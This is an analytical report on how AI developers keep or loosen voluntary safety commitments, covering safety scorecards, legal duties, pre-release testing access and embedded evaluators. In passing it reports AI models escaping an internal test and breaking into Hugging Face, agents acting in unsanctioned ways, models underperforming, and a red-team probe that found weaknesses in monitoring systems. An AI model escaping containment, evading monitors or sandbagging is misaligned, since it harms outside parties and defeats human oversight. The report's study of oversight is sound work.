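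*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* placed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle, and suggests that they share a reason to avoid a low score but have little reason to seek a high one. They had ranked at the top of the White House study a year earlier, which is another reason not to read much into a company's rank on one scorecard. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into taking part.

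The other scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

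The best grade for sharing information was a B+. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful systems, was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed that category. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported similarly poor marks for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in the December 2025 edition. As in the White House study, companies did better at describing what they do than at harder tasks.

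The leaders' grades have risen since the first edition in 2024. In that edition, Anthropic got a C and the five other companies got a D+ or lower, according to a magazine report quoted in a forum post, *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now have a C. But the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. A company's grade can still rise if it tests and publishes more while promising less about what it will do with the results. Changes to the index's indicators may also explain part of the rise.

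The grades depend far more on judgment than Zhu's counts do. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers are also prominent in warning about AI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The reviewers' finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it against the published frameworks. But it does not independently confirm Zhu's results, because both draw on some of the same documents.

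### Whether the law made a difference

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the meaning of "violation" remains unclear. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in about eight minutes. In the earlier example, a four-week delay cost $520 million, so the fine alone would not persuade a developer to wait, though the publicity might.

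The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in its AI Act. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The European Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

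Zhu compared three revisions from before 1 January 2026 with five from after it. On the strict reading, the share of material changes that were silent rose from 60% (92 of 153) to 67% (160 of 239). On the lenient reading, it rose from 23% to 35%. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause from so few revisions, and only two companies appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The results do not show that the law made companies more secretive, but there is also no sign in them that it made revisions easier to follow.

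The law requires companies to justify a revision but not to list what changed, so a company can explain in general terms why it made its rules more flexible and leave out most of the individual commitments it loosened. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and whether it tightens or loosens a commitment. The European code is somewhat stricter, but companies send the updates to the AI Office, not to the public.

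The law seems to have affected what companies publish. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and xAI published a renamed version of its own framework two days before SB 53 took effect. But in its 2026 revision, Microsoft weakened its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, explaining that it was aligning its schedule with "regulatory obligations". A legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a stricter voluntary promise to match it, and studies that check only whether companies obey the law would miss this.

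In June 2026 xAI revised its framework again. Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened the framework, and found no explanation, although SB 53 requires a justification for material changes. He doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and he may have missed a justification.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes in AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards in its own framework. OpenAI treated the coding model as highly capable in cybersecurity. It denied the allegation, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute shows why vague commitments matter more once they have legal force, because the threat of a fine does little to discipline a company that can decide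 what its commitment means after releasing the model.

Whether a company signed the European code is no better a guide to its behaviour. Mistral signed but came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, whose reviewers urged it to publish a full framework. Meta refused to sign, yet it added 57 commitments to its framework in 2026, more than any other company in the revisions that Zhu traced. Signatories scored slightly higher on the transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models after release. But they may already have been more open before they signed.

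### Private conduct, motive and cause

Scores based on published documents can be too low for a developer with excellent security and a short framework, and too high for one that ignores its own detailed framework. To look beyond these documents, the Future of Life Institute also surveys companies about matters such as whistleblower protection. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, and the four that did not included xAI and DeepSeek, which had already received some of the worst marks. The answers are still the companies' own claims, and only someone with access to internal records, such as an embedded evaluator, could check whether a company did what it promised.

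The motive for silent changes is even harder to establish. Zhu considers two explanations. In large organisations, the people who write a changelog may know about the changes they intended and miss the others. Alternatively, an organisation may tell outsiders about its new rules and say less about the ones it has loosened. Under the first explanation, silent changes would be haphazard. Under the second, weakenings would go unmentioned more often than other changes, which is what Zhu found on the strict reading. He thinks the second fits better but does not claim that anyone meant to conceal anything, since the writers may have been proud of what they had added. The evidence for the second explanation is thin, because the pattern almost disappears on the lenient reading.

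None of these studies records the commercial cost of keeping a particular promise, so researchers can't tell whether a company loosened a commitment because of commercial pressure or because it had learned that the old rule was unworkable, as the NIH arguably had when it relaxed its DNA guidelines. The timing of the changes gives mixed support to the commercial explanation. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 82% of the commitments it changed in October 2024, when its revenue was a small fraction of today's, and 93% in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened in their 2026 revisions, although their commercial stakes had also grown.

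In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. If the draft had been in force, xAI would have had to explain the release under its own rules. In August, the company dropped the capability thresholds from the framework. The timing is suggestive, but nobody outside xAI knows whether it dropped them to avoid having to explain the release.

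## Case histories of early access to AI models

Outsiders can learn more about a model by testing it than by reading its developer's documents. Since 2023, governments and private evaluators have asked developers to let them test models before release. The access developers granted, and the terms they set, are some of the most direct evidence of how they treat voluntary promises.

### The Bletchley promises

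In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers backed a plan to test the next generation of models together, before and after release. The plan was not legally binding, set no dates, and didn't specify which version of a model testers would get or for how long.

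Less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that three of the four leading developers had not let Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their latest models before release. The fourth, Google DeepMind, had given it some early access. Meta's Nick Clegg objected that companies could not go through separate tests in every country. AISI had received less access than Sunak had led people to expect. But it is hard to show that any developer broke its promise, because a developer could reply that it had promised only to cooperate on testing.

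Access improved during 2024. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release, and the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version and OpenAI's o1 before those came out.

Private evaluators had started earlier, on even looser terms. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 and Claude before their launch in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR describing its early work as informal pilots and saying that evaluators need formal access commitments. ARC had not tested the final version of GPT-4 or trained it further, and would have needed to do both to judge the launched model's dangers reliably.

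METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer, which was either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were of Chinese models that anyone could download, so METR didn't need the developers' permission.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the agreements, it would get access to major new models before and after their public release, work with the companies on research into risks and ways to reduce them, and suggest safety improvements.

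In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing early access agreements with CAISI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements to match the priorities of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI mainly tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks and whether they can help with biological and chemical weapons.

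The timing fits the regulatory-threat model. A day before CAISI announced the new agreements, the press reported that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the White House to consider compulsory review of models before release. The companies must have been negotiating before the reports appeared, but they may have known what officials were considering. President Trump's executive order on the subject, signed on 2 June, provided only for voluntary tests.

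Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that by early August the White House had completed a framework for measuring how well the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A White House official said that talks on next steps were under way. The framework covers only hacking, and participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

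Developers can refuse any of these tests. The public descriptions of the British and American agreements mention no penalty for withholding a model or leaving the agreement, although a company that left would probably lose goodwill in Washington. Because CAISI no longer publishes its research, outsiders may not learn that a developer has refused.

### The models withheld from Britain

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners may use. AISI had tested an earlier Mythos model but did not get this one. According to The Indian Express, the institute said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given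 the model to similar American organisations.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico's sources traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

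On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the reversal either. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

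| Claim | Source | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 | AISI's published letter, relaying Anthropic | Yes |
| AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September | A Cabinet Office spokesperson | Yes, though unnamed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from AISI | Politico's sources and a British official | No |
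| The United States applies this policy to every new frontier model | A senior US official, to Politico | No |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph; Narayan's public remarks fit it | Partly |
| AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | Yes |

Government policy explains the reported hold on the late-September models better than commercial interest does. Testing by AISI would have required Anthropic and OpenAI to give up some secrecy and staff time, but so does testing by Americans, which both companies allowed. METR, which is American, lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5 done in partnership with Anthropic and dated the day the model came out.

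The reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less clear, and Anthropic has not confirmed one. If the American policy covered every new frontier model, AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra at about the same time is hard to explain, unless American officials had already cleared that model. Export controls had led Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline in June, so it had a strong motive to keep Mythos 5.1 in the United States whether or not anyone asked. AISI had also recently described unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5, which might have annoyed Anthropic, but no evidence connects that with the decision.

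Even if officials caused the gap, they reportedly did so with a request, which a company could in principle refuse. But Anthropic and OpenAI had far more to lose by offending the US government, which could block their exports, than by disappointing the UK government, which relied on their goodwill. In this case the regulatory threat worked against oversight, because the US government wanted less sharing than the UK government did.

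It is also uncertain how fully access has returned. Narayan named only one model, which Google had announced on 30 September, and none of the reports said the White House had asked Google to hold anything back. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology could not count on any outcome being permanent.

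### Time, model versions and information

The number of agreements is a poor measure of how thorough the tests are. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by how much of the model testers can examine, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. At the lowest of three levels, testers can only question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information. At the highest, they can inspect its internal workings, retrain it and see comprehensive documentation. The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues argue that the lowest level might suit a minor update and the highest a much more capable model.

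Testing time has been the most contentious issue. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. The forum post *GPT-4o System Card* repeats this complaint in general terms. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

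In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The newspaper's account relies mostly on unnamed people. Anthropic also gave outside testers little time. Charnock and colleagues cite the company's own documentation that Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and AISI, a government body, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

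Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that testers have a 10% chance of finding on any working day. In n days, they find it with probability

1 − 0.9^n

which is 41% for five days and 88% for twenty. After five days of testing, a clean report would therefore be wrong more than half the time if the ability was there. Better access can make up for some of the lost time. If it doubled the daily chance to 20%, the testers would have a 67% chance in five days and would need nine or ten days to reach 88%.

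By most other measures, access has improved. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of o3 had early versions as well as the final launch candidate. In 2023, ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4. Some evaluators have also received versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. These versions matter because a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one, and someone who steals the model or a clever user might get past the refusal.

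Testers increasingly also see a model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This helps them tell a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to model releases.

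Evaluators are seeing more internal documents too. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR drew on existing internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

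Outside testers have tended to get deeper access and, at least before some releases, less time. Commercial pressure would produce this pattern, because a longer test uses up part of a model's lead over competitors, while letting testers read documents under a confidentiality agreement does not. The evidence is too patchy to show that commercial pressure is the cause. Developers also release models more often than they did in 2023 and have automated some of the testing, which could also explain the shorter tests.

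### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who only receives a model can't see how a developer uses it internally. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

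The second case followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate on its premises. They planned to stay two days but stayed six. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

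In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no comparable commitments. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

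NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier gives access close to an employee's, and so far only METR has it.

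OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the announced terms for two of them with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | People and time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Near that of internal risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
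| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from December 2026 | A few models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |

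METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

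These terms are much more generous than those of the earlier visits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI in the summer, or 18 working days in total, while Apollo's six people will put in roughly 500 working days over four months. But the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

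Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may not be neutral. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but reached a similar conclusion. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned its commitments under the White House accord but left out Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

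OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If that happens, the November terms will look like a first step. For now, OpenAI has given less than its chief executive promised two months earlier, a modest but clear case of a company loosening a voluntary commitment.

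Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Under their proposal, developers would give evaluators any information they request unless there is a specific reason to refuse. Transluce can request more access from OpenAI during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to the recommendation, but Anthropic still chooses who gets into the top tier.

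### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI both began by promising evaluators independence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

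Anthropic said that account did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators already known to the company controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. It published its tiers for evaluators a week later. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. Under a contract seen by Reuters, a developer could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

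Under the terms announced since then, evaluators have the final say over their conclusions, but developers control much of the evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn that a redaction weakened the evidence but be unable to judge by how much.

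Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a test, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only the refusal, which would be a much weaker warning than the engineer's account.

The most restrictive rule bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The public knows least about these models, and the company may be using them before anyone else has tested them. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a real check if the committee is willing to act, but it leaves the public no better informed about the newest models.

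METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident shows how dependence on a developer's goodwill affects what evaluators write. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also made the rare admission that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

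These evaluators have less trouble getting money than getting access. METR accepts free use of developers' models but no payment from them, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either.

### Why developers set limits

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safeguards learns how to get around them, and a leak of that knowledge could help criminals. Even limited technical access can reveal secrets, because small details in a model's output let experts work out its size and design. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed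 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

The companies also worry that evaluators will carry ideas to their competitors. One person told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both measures would limit leaks, but the second would also make each evaluator more dependent on one company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest alternatives that would reduce evaluators' independence less, such as physically separating them from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a break before they move to another developer.

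Trade secrets and safety evidence often overlap. A model's training method may explain both why it is good at coding and why it deceives its users. A developer who redacts that method may sincerely be protecting a secret and still remove the most useful part of the report. Outsiders can't tell from a redaction why the developer made it, so it matters that evaluators can object in public, as METR can to Anthropic's redactions.

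OpenAI can already redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, so restricting which employees Apollo may talk to adds little protection against leaks and makes it harder for Apollo to learn what the company has overlooked. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and the restriction may be meant to prevent misunderstandings, but the company also has an obvious interest in choosing whom assessors hear from.

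Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies such a period, because an unrepaired weakness is dangerous once it is public. If a model is about to go on sale, though, the same delay could let the company release it before the public is warned.

If each of METR's six people took up all of one Anthropic employee's working time for a year, those employees' share of revenue would be about $40 million, compared with $520 million in the earlier example of a four-week delay. Embedded evaluators can work while the company trains and releases models on its own schedule, and NDTV reports that AI companies promote them as a way to advance safely without slowing down.

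Embedded assessment is unusually attractive to a developer under commercial pressure. It gives outsiders far more information than a week of testing before a launch, with almost no effect on the developer's lead. The evaluators can report and escalate what they find, but the company still decides when to release the model.

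## Case histories of safety commitments under commercial pressure

A developer that controls its own release dates can still promise in advance how it will set them. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such promises and later loosened them with their rivals in mind. In the summer and autumn of 2026, both also stopped some of their own work at a cost, although no law required it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

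The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* consisted mainly of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. The company wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up. The second version, in October 2024, changed many details but kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

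Anthropic's pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version made the exception much broader. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US government to act. Many readers still took the pledge as unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

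Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out how rivals' behaviour affects Anthropic's obligations for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

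| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed its rivals' overall safety, and to delay until it can |
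| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix promises no delay when several developers are close together and some are more careful than others, as has been the case so far. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety case. The chance that all four can is only 41%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

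The revision also changed Anthropic's default when it does not know how careful its rivals are. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if it found that a rival was reckless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if it finds that its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead. Because developers rarely know much about each other's internal precautions, the default matters more than the conditions for departing from it.

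In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. The US government had also become less interested in safety rules. Finally, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

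Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. This argument assumes that rivals would not follow a pause and that having Anthropic at the frontier makes AI safer. Williams and Freund object that a pause would have shown that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act. No leading developer has tried a long pause, so nobody knows which side is right.

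thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any developer worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them too, without adding the new transparency measures that came with the change. They also point out that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

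Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably after studying it. They thought that Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that if it had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it in detail. Anthropic had argued that burdensome consequences for crossing a threshold gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. It now has to publish regular risk reports, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks.

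On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgment than it liked. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Critics can say that Anthropic dropped a rule just as it was about to become binding, and defenders can reply that the rule was already hard to apply. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, although its policy did not yet require one.

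Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and said it had put its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost. It kept the promises it could meet on those terms and rewrote the more demanding one before it had to act on it. The episode is good evidence that a developer may revise a promise in advance to avoid a sacrifice, but it does not show whether Anthropic would have paused if the old policy had still required it. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, which leaves pausing optional.

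### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dealt with the same worry ten months earlier. It rates a model High if the model greatly increases an existing danger, such as a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

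Fortune (2025) read this as a willingness to consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune's reading goes slightly further than the text, which concerns weaker safeguards, not their absence. But the conditions are easier to meet than they look. If OpenAI's protection normally scores 8 out of 10 and a rival's scores 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass as more companies release poorly protected models, because one more adds little danger when several are already on the market.

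The clause is closer to the exception in Anthropic's 2024 policy than to the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI starts from strict safeguards, and to use the clause it must prove that a rival lacks them and tell the public. It would find it hard to do so quietly without breaking the framework. However, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider what other developers have released when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient in ordinary cases, so rivals' conduct could influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

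Critics focused more on the framework's vagueness. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch thought the new version was better organised than the old one, but complained that it was not much of a commitment because it did not say how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The Decoder noted that the new version appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety tests.

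### OpenAI's framework after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Both provisions became relevant in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

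OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after internal tests of Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical, and two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, describes a framework for codifying its new training practices as still in progress. OpenAI therefore built and released a Critical model before it finished rewriting the rules for such models.

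It is debatable whether OpenAI halted development as its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training continued under the strictest security rules while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, but it wrote the standard, met it and judged its own compliance within four weeks.

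OpenAI's actual practice became stricter. It isolated its test environments more thoroughly and, for its most capable models, began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power those runs use. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company trained frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

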